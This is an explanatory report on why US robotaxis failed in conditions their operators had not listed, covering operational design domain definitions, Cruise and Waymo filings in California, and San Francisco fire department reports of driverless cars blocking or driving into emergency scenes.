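# Robotaxi failures in conditions their operators had not listed

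## What an operational design domain is, and how to tell why a car failed

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all of the driving, but only in conditions its developer has chosen in advance: certain roads, speeds, weather and hours. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD), or domain for short. California regulators approve a driverless service for a stated domain.

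Between 2022 and 2026, robotaxis in US cities drove into fire scenes, wet concrete, floodwater and closed freeway lanes, and whole groups of them stalled at a festival and during a blackout. Each case has two possible kinds of explanation. The people who wrote the operational design domain may never have thought of the condition, or never have written down what the car should do in it. Or the document may have been adequate, but the car misread the scene, chose the wrong action, or waited for human help that came too late. The repair depends on which explanation is right, because adding a line to the document won't fix a car that mistakes deep water for wet asphalt.

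### How a robotaxi drives, asks for help and stops

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, describes the three kinds of sensor on its cars in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar uses laser pulses to measure distance and capture the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks how fast things move and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. The car also has a detailed map, which Waymo treats as one more input. Because the map already holds the fixed layout of the street, the onboard computer can use its processing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

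Two components then interpret the sensor data, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The faster one combines the three sensor streams and outputs objects and their properties. The slower one, a vision-language model (a model that handles images and text together) trained using Google's Gemini, interprets what the scene means. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, but the slower model contributes a signal to take another route or turn around. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks the ones that fail.

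Waymo added that layer because engineers struggle to see how a pure end-to-end network, which turns pixels directly into steering commands, reaches a decision. Waymo's design is a compromise in which the components are trained together and pass each other learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training. The system also produces explicit objects and road elements that engineers can inspect. With components trained together like this, the line between "did not see it" and "saw it and chose badly" is less sharp than it sounds, even for people with access to the logs.

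When the software cannot work out how to handle a scene, it can send a question to remote assistance staff, who usually answer without steering the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these agents do not watch the cars continuously. They respond to requests from the car, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but if one car in twenty requested help at the same moment, the 70 agents would receive 150 requests.

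Those 70 include a US-based Event Response Team, which coordinates with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions. Only this team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). So when a car stops in a bad place and its software will not move it, moving it depends on this smaller team or on somebody walking up to the car.

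The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The car gets there by a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over to the kerb or braking to a halt in its lane. The definition concerns only the state of the car, so a stop can meet it and still block a fire engine behind.

### The definition, in words and in symbols

The standard definition of an operational design domain comes from J3016, the vocabulary of automated driving published by the engineering society SAE International. ASAM, an association that writes automotive testing standards, quotes the 2021 edition in a concept paper for OpenODD, its language for describing domains. The domain consists of the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function", such as environmental, geographical and time-of-day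 restrictions, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Robotaxis belong to level 4 on SAE's scale of automation because they don't need a human ready to take over but work only inside their domain, a limit that a level 5 system would not have.

The key words are "specifically designed", because a domain describes the conditions engineers intended the system to handle, which may differ from those it meets on the street. ASAM therefore uses a second term, the operational domain, for real-world conditions. ISO (2022), in a draft of its domain standard ISO 34503, adds the current operational domain, meaning the conditions around the car at this moment. A car can leave its design domain while staying on the same street if heavy rain starts or a pipe bursts. The draft sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather,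 but also data connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself). ISO (2023) published the final standard in August 2023.

Operators write much more about their domains than they release. The declared domain is the part an operator has published or filed with a regulator, and it is usually the only part outsiders can argue about.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the SAE definition never explains what an "operating condition" or a "restriction" is, and offers a version in set notation. Pick a list of attributes, such as road type, presence of pedestrians and speed. Each attribute has a range of possible values, D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₙ. The operational domain (OD) is every combination of those values:

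OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A statement compares one attribute with one value, for instance "speed is below 60 km/h". A specification joins statements with "and" and "not", and any combination x in the operational domain either satisfies it or does not. The design domain is then

ODD = { x in OD : Spec(x) is true }

or, in words, every condition in the operating world that satisfies the written specification. Shakeri's example has three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, and speeds up to 60 km/h. A motorway at 50 km/h with nobody on foot is inside. Put one pedestrian on the hard shoulder and it is outside. The same formula tells the car when to give up. While driving, it measures the current conditions and evaluates the specification on them, a process called domain monitoring. If the result turns false, the car has left its domain.

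The notation also shows how a condition can be left out. A specification may omit an attribute that the operational domain contains, or the attribute may be missing from the original list, in which case no combination in the operational domain includes it. Shakeri adds that a car may have no sensor for an attribute, such as smoke in the air, so it could not apply even a well-written line about smoke.

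### What happens to a condition nobody named

Take a specification of three lines, invented for illustration:

- Road type: city street
- Speed: at most 35 mph
- Rain: at most 7.6 mm per hour

The rain figure is the top of the "moderate" band in an industry lexicon that ASAM draws on. Suppose the rain from a storm stopped an hour ago, and a dip in a city street is still under 40 centimetres of water. A robotaxi approaches at 25 mph. All three lines are true, but none of them covers water on the road.

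Under a permissive reading, an attribute that the specification leaves out may take any value. Shakeri calls this the permissive assumption and gives the example of a specification that omits road type and so allows every type of road. The specification here omits water depth, so under this reading the flooded street is inside the domain however deep the water is.

A restrictive reading reverses the default and forbids anything that is not named. Nobody named standing water, so the flooded street is outside the domain and the car should not enter it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) compare the two readings in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* and build their tool on the restrictive one. ASAM also recommends the restrictive reading as the overall setting, citing earlier British guidance which argues that it is the one that fits J3016, because engineers are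 unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system for a feature they did not foresee.

That argument seems right, but it leaves out a drawback of the restrictive reading. Applied literally to the three lines above, that reading also forbids traffic lights, parked cars and pedestrians, because the lines don't mention those either. An author who intends the restrictive reading has to list everything ordinary the car will encounter before it can leave the depot.

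Mixed rules are meant to shorten the job. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, excludes every unmentioned attribute, but mentioning an attribute includes all of its unmentioned sub-attributes. ISO's 2022 draft has the second half of this rule, requiring a developer who picks a broad attribute to make sure that all of its predefined sub-attributes also belong to the domain. This can include conditions the developer did not intend. If the shared vocabulary lists standing water as a sub-attribute of "city street", the first line of the example lets the flooded street back in without mentioning water.

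Changing the vocabulary can also change whether a condition falls inside the domain. Under ASAM's permissive mode, a condition missing from the vocabulary counts as outside the domain, but adding it to the vocabulary later moves it inside, even if nobody edits the specification. Under this rule, a committee that added "flooded roadway" for completeness would also be permitting cars to drive through one. The British guidance quoted in the same concept paper calls a missing condition unclear under a permissive reading, which is perhaps more accurate. ASAM (2025) has since published OpenODD as a standard, version 1.0.0.

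A specification can also forbid conditions that the car cannot detect. Suppose the car's monitor measures only the three attributes in the example. On the flooded street it records "city street, 25 mph, no rain", exactly as it did there the day before the storm. Because the inputs are identical, the output must be identical too, whichever reading was intended. The restrictive reading would let a regulator tell the operator afterwards that the car should not have been there. To keep the car out beforehand, the software would have to detect that something unlisted is present, which is much harder than checking a list. Both ASAM and ISO concede that no practical definition will cover everything, and ask for fallback manoeuvres for that reason.

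An unlisted condition is one that the declared domain neither includes nor excludes by name. Whether the car was allowed to drive in it depends on how the domain is read, and an operator that publishes a list of conditions without saying which reading applies leaves that question open.

### A list of conditions does not tell the car what to do

Suppose the operator responds by adding a fourth line, "standing water, at most 10 centimetres". The new line names the condition and sets a limit, but it doesn't specify what the car should do. The car could still cross at walking pace, change lanes to avoid the deepest part, turn around, or stop and ask for help. The line also doesn't specify how the car should judge the depth of brown water from above.

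Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), of the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, address this gap in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. They start from the point that domain specifications describe where a system may operate but don't prescribe what it must demonstrably do there. They distinguish three levels of description, and a tester can pass or fail only the third. A manoeuvre is a bare control action, such as braking. A behaviour has a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. A competency is a behaviour plus the conditions and a standard to meet, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap, measured against stated limits.

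Their taxonomy lists 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for city streets and five for hubs such as freight depots. The same template describes what triggers each behaviour, when it begins and ends, what the car must detect, how to measure success, and how the conditions change the requirement. Combining a behaviour with a set of conditions produces a family of test scenarios. The domain supplies only the conditions. ISO's 2022 draft similarly distinguishes a domain from a scenario, although it lets conditions depend on one another, for example a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain.

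The 21 behaviours also show how easily a list of behaviours can have gaps. The list includes responding to emergency vehicles on highways but not on city streets. It includes obeying traffic signals and stop signs but has no separate entry for a dark signal, a traffic light that has lost power. The three engineers call the taxonomy illustrative and incomplete, and they stress that it does not describe Torc's internal process, so these gaps are not evidence of faults in the company's trucks. A car most needs fallback behaviours, including handovers and the move to a minimal risk condition, when it meets conditions that are not on the list, but the engineers find that published benchmarks cover these behaviours poorly.

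In this second kind of omission, called a missing behaviour requirement, the condition lies inside the domain, but nobody adequately specified what the car must do in it. Missing behaviour requirements and unlisted conditions together make up the specification gap.

### Five questions to ask of a failure

The distinctions above give a test for any incident, with questions about the document first, then the car, then the people who run the fleet.

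| Question | What a "no" means | On the flooded street |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did anyone name the condition in the declared domain? | Unlisted condition (a specification gap) | No line mentions standing water |
| 2. Did anyone write down what the car must do in it? | Missing behaviour requirement (a specification gap) | The domain allows shallow water, with no rule on speed or turning back |
| 3. Did the car detect the condition? | Perception failure | The software took the water for wet asphalt |
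| 4. Did the car choose the required action? | Policy failure | The software registered deep water, had a rule to turn back, and drove on |
| 5. Did the support behind the fleet hold? | Fleet support failure | The car stopped and asked for help, and nobody answered for twenty minutes |

A condition that the domain explicitly excludes still counts as named, and the vehicle must stay out of it or get out. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must operate safely within the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition. ISO's draft adds the option of continuing in a degraded mode, for instance at lower speed. An empty robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it can only stop or slow down.

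Question 4 depends on question 2. If nobody wrote a requirement for the situation, a bad choice by the car counts as a specification gap rather than a policy failure. Without this rule, almost every incident would be classed as a policy failure, because everyone knows afterward what the car should have done. Traffic law also counts as a written requirement, whether or not an engineer copied it into the specification. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, so an operator there cannot claim that nothing was specified. The operator might still have lacked an adequate requirement, one that specifies how long the car waits when drivers on the other three approaches ignore the rule, or whether it should ask for remote assistance first.

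Several answers can be "no" at once, and one can cause another. If nobody lists standing water, nobody may think to label it in the training data, and then the car has no good way of detecting it. The answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 are then all "no", and calling the incident "a perception failure" or "a specification gap" names only one of several linked causes. However, a system that interprets scenes well in general may handle a condition that no document mentions. Waymo hopes its vision-language model will do this in cases like the burning vehicle.

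Question 5 is separate because it covers fleet support failures, in which each car did what it was designed to do but the people, network or procedures behind the fleet could not keep up. For example, a car that stops and waits for advice is following its instructions, but fifty cars that do this in the same neighbourhood can close it to traffic.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Answering the five questions properly requires the operator's internal requirements, the car's logs and the record of remote assistance requests. Operators keep most of this confidential, and federal crash reports fill only part of the gap. An order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*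 notes that under the June 2025 version, companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was inside its domain, and the narrative of the crash. Domain status bears directly on question 1, and a frank narrative would often answer questions 3 and 4.

Remote assistance is no easier to study. On 3 February 2026 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent seven operators 14 questions each, covering subjects that included how often humans intervene, according to his office. By the end of March he was urging federal safety officials to investigate and accusing the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's post on remote assistance gives the number of agents and cars but not the number of requests, which outsiders would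 need to work out how much spare capacity the system has.

Outsiders therefore infer the cause of a failure from public filings and from the repair. The most useful filing is often the Part 573 report, the defect report a manufacturer files with NHTSA when it recalls a product. The type of repair also seems to indicate the cause. If the operator narrows the domain, the domain was presumably too wide. New software suggests that the car misread something or chose badly, and extra staff suggest that the operator had too few people in support.

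None of these inferences is safe, because narrowing the domain is the quickest response to almost any problem. The York guidance recommends further restrictions whenever a developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within the existing ones, whatever the reason. An operator whose cars cannot detect floodwater and an operator that forgot to list floodwater in the domain may both respond by keeping cars away from low-lying streets after a storm, so the cause cannot be inferred from the restriction.

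A software update is just as ambiguous. It can contain a better detector, a different decision rule, a requirement that nobody had written before, or all three. In a system like Waymo's, training adjusts perception and planning together, so even the engineers may be unable to tell which change produced the improvement. Extra staff can mean that the old team was too small for a foreseeable load, or that the software requests help too often and hiring people was faster than fixing it.

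The date of a filing also matters. A filing written after an incident may state clearly what the car should do in floodwater, but question 2 is whether anyone had written that down by the day the car drove into the water. A manufacturer has no particular reason to discuss that in a recall report. Manufacturers also write these reports with lawsuits in mind, so lawyers may have influenced the wording.

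Independent investigators can sometimes learn more. All seven operators told Senator Markey that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. If true, that would rule out one class of failure under question 5. But Markey's office notes that the federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigated an incident with a Waymo car, and that this investigation casts doubt on the claim.

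## What the operators' lists said

If the engineers never thought of floodwater or wet concrete, those conditions should be missing from the lists that existed when the cars failed. Parts of those lists are public. Operators filed their domains with California regulators, standards bodies published vocabularies for describing a domain, and regulators and Waymo published lists of the skills a driverless car needs.

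Two state agencies receive the operators' filings. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and it requires every applicant to identify the car's domain. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers. It requires a Passenger Safety Plan and a copy of the domain that the DMV approved, but it doesn't review the domain.

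### Cruise and Waymo, 2021 to 2023

The California DMV (2021) announced deployment permits for Waymo and for Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, on 30 September 2021. Cruise started with a small operating domain, much narrower than Waymo's.

| Domain | Area and roads | Hours | Speed | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, September 2021 | Surface streets in parts of San Francisco | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Up to 30 mph | Light rain and light fog allowed |
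| Cruise, December 2022 | Local and arterial roads in all of San Francisco; no bridges, tunnels, overpasses or underpasses | All | Up to 35 mph | No heavy fog, heavy rain, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow |
| Waymo, 2021 to 2022 | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | All | Roads up to 65 mph | Rain and light fog allowed |
| Waymo, November 2025 | All road types in large parts of Northern and Southern California | All | All speed limits | All weather except widespread snow or ice on the road |

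In February 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) stated the early weather limits as exclusions, barring both companies from carrying passengers in heavy fog or heavy rain. Cruise received its first permit for paid driverless rides in June. The CPUC's *CPUC Issues First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Permit* already lists all six kinds of excluded weather, including heavy smoke. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) adds that Cruise's cars would stay off active railway crossings and out of lanes with light rail.

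In a letter of 15 December 2022, the DMV then let Cruise expand to the whole city. It added steep hills and roundabouts, raised the speed limit and removed the night-only rule, but kept the weather exclusions. Cruise's published domain gave no figure for "heavy" rain or smoke, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of either required a car to stop.

Cruise (2022) also filed a Passenger Safety Plan, which it sent to the CPUC the day after this table of limits. The plan's passage on "conditions in the ODD" gives two examples, "parades or roadway closures due to emergency scenarios". Cruise would handle them with automatic detection and temporary restrictions, and one car that found a closed road could warn the whole fleet. So Cruise had considered emergency closures and placed them inside its domain.

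The plan also covers fires. Staff would mark an area to avoid on the cars' map, call back any car already inside it, and send emergency responders to any car that could not get out safely. Cruise listed these instructions under natural disasters, next to an earthquake protocol, and their purpose is to get the passenger out. They work only if someone at Cruise learns of the fire before a car arrives, which is plausible for a wildfire but much less so for a kitchen fire.

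Cruise also wrote that a car would change its route if police officers directed it to avoid an area. An attached guide for first responders adds that Cruise designed the car to recognise emergency vehicles by their lights and sirens and to yield to them. The plan describes connections through several mobile carriers, and if any part of the system had a problem, the car would stop at the nearest safe place. Stopping is sensible for one car, but the plan applies this rule to each car separately, and a mobile network that fails for one car in a neighbourhood may well fail for all of them.

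Waymo's filing that month was broader but described the domain in less detail. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which runs the city's buses and streets, quoted it in *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023). According to the protest, Waymo wanted to run a paid service throughout the city at all hours, with a fleet of unlimited size, on roads that included freeways. The California Public Utilities Commission approved both companies' requests on 10 August 2023, and later stayed its approval of Cruise's.

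### Waymo's domain in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Waymo had removed nearly every limit except geography. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types that a ride-hailing car can reach, all speed limits and all hours. The weather entry includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The one exclusion is driving without a human when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". The DMV had approved the same text, apart from the map, in March 2025, so it was in force during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and the floods of 2026.

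Few conditions are clearly outside a domain written like this. A specification normally leaves open whether an unmentioned condition is allowed, but Waymo's wording comes close to allowing it. A flooded street still counts as a street, and floodwater is arguably one of the "other conditions", although that phrase is in the weather entry and could mean only precipitation. The snow exclusion counts against this narrow interpretation because it concerns snow that has built up on the road. Waymo was already treating the state of the road surface as part of the weather, so it could have mentioned standing water in the same place.

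Another carmaker, Mercedes-Benz, did exclude floodwater for its system, which drives private cars on California freeways in daytime at up to 40 mph. The system's exclusions on the California DMV's permit page of November 2026 begin with "Flooded highways", followed by heavy smoke, heavy dust, heavy fog and snowstorms. An earlier version of the page, from before the 2026 floods, also excludes flooded highways. Floodwater was therefore not too obscure to appear in a California filing, although the decision was easier for Mercedes-Benz because its cars have a human driver who can take over.

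Waymo also reserved the right to narrow its operations from day to day, for example around certain road features or in certain weather. A car that meets conditions outside these temporary limits should be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo doesn't publish the limits, so its declared domain shows only the most that the DMV allowed, and Waymo's staff may have allowed less on a given evening.

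The lists are so short partly because of the form. California's regulation defines a domain by geographic area, roadway type, speed range, environmental conditions and "other domain constraints", and both companies' tables follow these headings closely. A hose across the street or a lane closed for one night has no obvious place except under the last heading, which Cruise used mainly to say that it might restrict itself further. The DMV also asks applicants to describe "commonly occurring restricted conditions" in which the car cannot operate, which an applicant could do honestly without mentioning a citywide power cut.

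### What the standard vocabularies offered

Engineers who wanted a longer list could have used *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, by Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, which NHTSA published in 2018. It sorts conditions under six headings: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. It also includes a checklist based on these headings, on which a developer marks each item as inside or outside a particular system's domain.

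That checklist includes several of the conditions behind the later failures. It lists flooded roadways and standing water among the road conditions caused by weather. Its traffic conditions include traffic altered by an accident, an emergency vehicle, a closed road or a special event. The entry for traffic management zones covers temporary lane closures and people directing traffic by hand. Connectivity includes the link between the car and a remote fleet management centre.

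The British standards body BSI followed in 2020 with PAS 1883, a taxonomy with the three top-level headings that ISO 34503 later used. PAS 1883 also lists flooded roadways, separately from wet roads and standing water. It also lists roadworks, as temporary structures, and special vehicles such as ambulances and police cars.

NHTSA's checklist includes concrete as an ordinary road surface, beside asphalt and gravel, meaning concrete that has set. PAS 1883 has an entry for surface contamination that could, if read broadly, include freshly poured concrete. Neither vocabulary distinguishes concrete too wet to carry a car, although both cover the construction site around it.

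These vocabularies are voluntary, and neither Cruise nor Waymo had to go through them line by line in a public filing. If the DMV had required a completed copy of NHTSA's checklist, Waymo would have had to mark flooded roadways as inside or outside its operating domain. It might still have marked them as inside, but the regulator could then have questioned that specific entry, for example by asking how deep the water could be.

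### The lists of driving skills

California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, drew up a list of behavioural competencies, things an automated car should be able to do in normal traffic. NHTSA included 28 of them in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of 2016, before either company had a California deployment permit.

The list covers situations close to those in which the robotaxis later failed. One entry covers following police officers and first responders who control traffic, including when their directions override a signal. Others cover emergency vehicles, work zones, temporary traffic control devices such as cones, detours, and ordinary citizens who direct traffic after a crash.

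Waymo's 2017 safety report adopted all 28 behavioural competencies and added 19 more. The additions include navigating around unexpected closures of a lane, junction or street, responding to weather beyond the car's capability, and responding to unexpected lighting conditions such as power outages. Waymo had therefore considered blackouts years before the one in San Francisco, though apparently as a lighting problem. The updated report (Waymo, 2020) also includes a section on behavioural competencies.

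Torc's engineers use a stricter definition, in which a competency includes conditions and a measurable standard. By that definition, most of these entries are only behaviours. "Follow the police officer", for example, has no pass mark. If a car obeyed a clear hand signal at noon in nine tests out of ten, its developer would still have to decide whether that was enough and how the car should respond to an officer with a torch at midnight.

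### The seven conditions compared

The table compares public documents with seven conditions from the incidents of 2022 to 2026. "Vocabularies" means NHTSA's 2018 checklist and PAS 1883, and "skills lists" means the 28 competencies plus Waymo's additions. Cruise's column covers its domain and its safety plan.

| Condition | Cruise, December 2022 | Waymo's domain, 2025–26 | Vocabularies | Skills lists |
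|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency scene | Named, as inside the domain: "roadway closures due to emergency scenarios"; heavy smoke excluded | No mention | Named: accidents and emergency vehicles | Named: yield to emergency vehicles, follow first responders |
| Fresh concrete | No mention | No mention | Roadworks named, wet concrete not | Work zones named, wet concrete not |
| Flooded road | No mention; heavy rain excluded | Not by name; "all rain, fog, and other conditions" included | Named: flooded roadways | Not by name; Waymo added weather beyond the car's capability |
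| Crowds with a congested phone network | Parades named; a system problem leads to a stop | No mention | Special events and connectivity named separately | Events with people directing traffic named, network not |
| Dark signals over a wide area | No mention | No mention | Signals named, outages not | Signals named; Waymo added power outages as a lighting problem |
| Closed freeway lane | Freeways outside the domain | Freeways included; closures not mentioned | Named: temporary lane closures | Named: temporary traffic control devices, lane closures |
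| Police directing traffic | Named: car reroutes if police direct it away | No mention | Named: human-directed traffic | Named: follow police controlling traffic |

Waymo's declared domain names none of the seven conditions, so all seven count as unlisted under the definition used here. The gap in the specification is smaller than this suggests, because the same text allows many conditions without naming them. Other published lists in the field name most of the seven. Emergency scenes, flooded roads, closed lanes and police directing traffic had all appeared in such lists by 2018, and only fresh concrete has no entry of its own in any list.

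The two remaining conditions are combinations. Crowds and the data connection were both listed, but no entry describes a crowd overloading the connection. Similarly, a car might handle one junction with dark signals correctly, but the fleet could still get into trouble when hundreds of junctions go dark together. Every list describes one car meeting one condition at a time, which is reasonable but leaves out what happens when the same condition affects every car in a district at once.

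For conditions that are on the lists, the gap is more likely to be a missing behaviour requirement. An operator that included freeways and knew of temporary lane closures could easily name the condition, but it may still have lacked an adequate rule for a taper of cones with a gap in it. The public lists do not show whether the operator lacked such a rule or had one that the software failed to follow.

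### What the public text leaves out

Waymo's full application to the DMV is longer than anything in the table, and some of it is secret. When someone requested a copy under public records law, Waymo redacted what it considered trade secrets, and the requester challenged the redactions. Waymo then sued the DMV, and the Sacramento County Superior Court (2022) ruled in Waymo's favor, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*. The protected material includes Waymo's plans for emergencies and how its software handles San Francisco's hills and one-way streets.

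This is harder to get around because the CPUC, which invites public comment, leaves questions about driving to the DMV, which holds the redacted file. San Francisco's transport officials had asked the CPUC to examine how Cruise's cars respond to traffic officers and emergency vehicles. Cruise (2021) answered that the DMV is responsible for these matters, as well as for the domain and how the car reacts when it leaves the domain. The CPUC still takes that position. San Diego's transit agency cited the 2025 blackout when it protested against Waymo's expansion, and staff replied in California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe operation on public roads is the DMV's responsibility. They did ask Waymo how it protects riders during large disruptions.

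Conditions marked as named in the table were written down, but redaction can hide other entries, so "no mention" means only no public mention. For example, Waymo's declared domain doesn't mention dark traffic signals, but a few days after the blackout Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) stated that the company designs its cars to treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) also describes a general process for finding the traffic laws that apply in each area and building them into the system. That process should cover dark signals and police directions even though the domain lists neither.

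## Driverless cars at fires and other emergency scenes, from 2022

Cruise's filings listed emergency road closures as within its operating domain. But driverless cars first got into regular trouble at emergency scenes, and San Francisco's firefighters recorded what happened.

### What the crews reported

San Francisco Fire Department officers write reports to the chief when something unusual affects a crew. The earliest of these *Unusual Occurrence* reports to involve a driverless car describes an incident on 5 April 2022. Shortly after 4 a.m., Engine 12 was heading to a fire with lights and sirens on when it reached a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The engine would normally have gone around, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped beside the garbage truck, blocking the street. The engine waited until the garbage collector ran back and moved the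 truck.

Other cars drove over hoses or stopped on them. On 12 June 2022 a car stopped at charged hoses (full of pressurized water) lying across Anza Street, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph and drove over them. On 24 January 2023 a Cruise car stopped on top of a hose, between a crew and their engine. An officer reached its operator over the intercom, and the car moved about five minutes later. On 9 May another Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose outside a fire station and damaged fittings that a senior officer valued at several thousand dollars.

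Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, reports that a Cruise car kept advancing towards firefighters and hoses at a fire on Hayes Street. A firefighter shouted at it, banged on its hood and eventually stopped it by smashing its window. Mission Local dates this to 22 January 2023, while SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) gives 23 January.

The day with the most reports was 21 March 2023, when a windstorm brought down a record number of trees. On Clay Street the trees pulled down the overhead wires that power the city's trolleybuses, and Engine 41 closed the block with caution tape and folding signs. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a low-hanging wire on their roofs and kept going uphill. They went through a second line of tape before the tension in the wire stopped them. The wire was dead only because the transit agency had already cut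 the power at the crew's request. Two Cruise employees came to take manual control, and the cars had to reverse half a block downhill to get free of the wire.

In many reports, the car simply stopped and did not move. On 5 June 2023 a Waymo car kept Engine 2 from leaving its station for more than two minutes. Two days later another Waymo car blocked the same engine for more than eight minutes, and the crew could not respond to a medical call.

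The most serious report came from an ambulance crew that treated a pedestrian with life-threatening injuries on Harrison Street on 14 August 2023. Police and fire vehicles were shielding the patient on the left. The crew wrote that two stopped Cruise cars filled the two lanes on the right, and that a police officer had to move a patrol car to let the ambulance out. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital. The crew believed the delay had contributed to the outcome, but nobody had measured it, and two days later a supervisor was still trying to find out how long it had lasted. Cruise denied that its cars had held up the ambulance.

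### How many incidents there were

The number of fire department reports rose quickly. SFMTA's filing of 31 May 2023 summarised 18, which it described as a subset. SFist's *SF Fire Chief Fumes Over Self-Driving Robotaxis Blocking First Responders* (2023) reported 39 in June, and Mission Local counted 55 by 8 August. The Truth About Cars' *Cruise Robotaxi Drives Into Wet Cement, More Mishaps With Fire Trucks* later gave a total above 66, which it attributed to the police, though the figure probably comes from the fire department.

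These numbers count only the incidents that crews reported. On 26 April 2023 a senior officer at the San Francisco Fire Department noted that many incidents were probably going unreported, and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews reported them. In June the department introduced a separate form, "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", with fields for the company, number plate and response time. Both changes could have raised the count even if the cars had behaved as before.

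The file also has duplicates. Two officers reported the same hose drill of 14 April, in which a Cruise car stopped at the traffic cones and then drove through the stream of water. In one report from June, the Cruise car had someone in the driver's seat. The 55 reports therefore probably describe somewhat fewer than 55 separate driverless incidents, and an unknown number of others went unrecorded.

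The city also kept a broader tally, covering blocked traffic and delayed buses as well as emergencies. SFMTA counted 24 incidents in January 2023, 93 in March and 87 in April. By August the total since driverless service began was almost 600, fire chief Jeanine Nicholson and other city officials told the CPUC at a conference on 7 August. According to their slides, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly. Without that figure, the city could not calculate an incident rate.

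### The collision with a fire engine in August 2023

Three days after the conference, the CPUC let both companies expand. On 16 August, SFMTA (2023) and two other San Francisco agencies asked the commission to suspend Cruise's permission.

The next night, shortly after 10 p.m., a Cruise car with one passenger entered a junction in the Tenderloin district on a green light and collided with a fire engine heading to an emergency. An ambulance took the passenger away with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe (Hull, 2023, *Cruise robotaxi hits San Francisco firetruck*).

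Greg Dieterich, who ran Cruise's San Francisco service, said the fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which complicated the car's ability to "chart the emergency vehicle's path". Hetzner (2023), in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*, calls this little excuse, because emergency vehicles may break ordinary traffic rules and the industry has worried about that for years.

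Hetzner seems right, and fire crews had already reported two similar near misses. On 25 April, Truck 3 was crossing Geary Street while all other traffic waited, and a Cruise car kept lurching towards its path. On 11 June, the same truck was crossing Leavenworth Street against a red light, after its crew had made sure that other drivers had stopped. A Cruise car entered the junction and braked only a few feet from the truck's rear wheels.

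Cruise's documents listed emergency vehicles as a condition, and California law required the car to yield, so the specification covered this case. Either the car detected the engine too late or it predicted the engine's path wrongly. Dieterich's wording suggests the second. Prediction falls somewhere between perception and policy, and saying more would require Cruise's logs.

Cruise agreed with state officials to halve its San Francisco fleet immediately while they investigated. The cut would reduce how often its cars encountered fire engines, but it did not change how the cars would behave when they did.

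### Why the software finds these scenes hard

Fire scenes have no fixed layout, so a driverless car's map is little help. Engines park across lanes or against the traffic, and crews lay hose from wherever the hydrant is. An engine with its lights flashing may be passing through, parked for an hour or about to reverse, and the car behind needs to respond differently in each case.

Many objects at the scene, such as hoses and caution tape, also would not physically stop a car. People know what these objects mean because they have been taught. A hose is low and flat enough for a car to roll over, and its shape doesn't show that firefighters may depend on the water inside or that California law forbids driving over it. Caution tape is thin, moves in the wind and gives way on contact.

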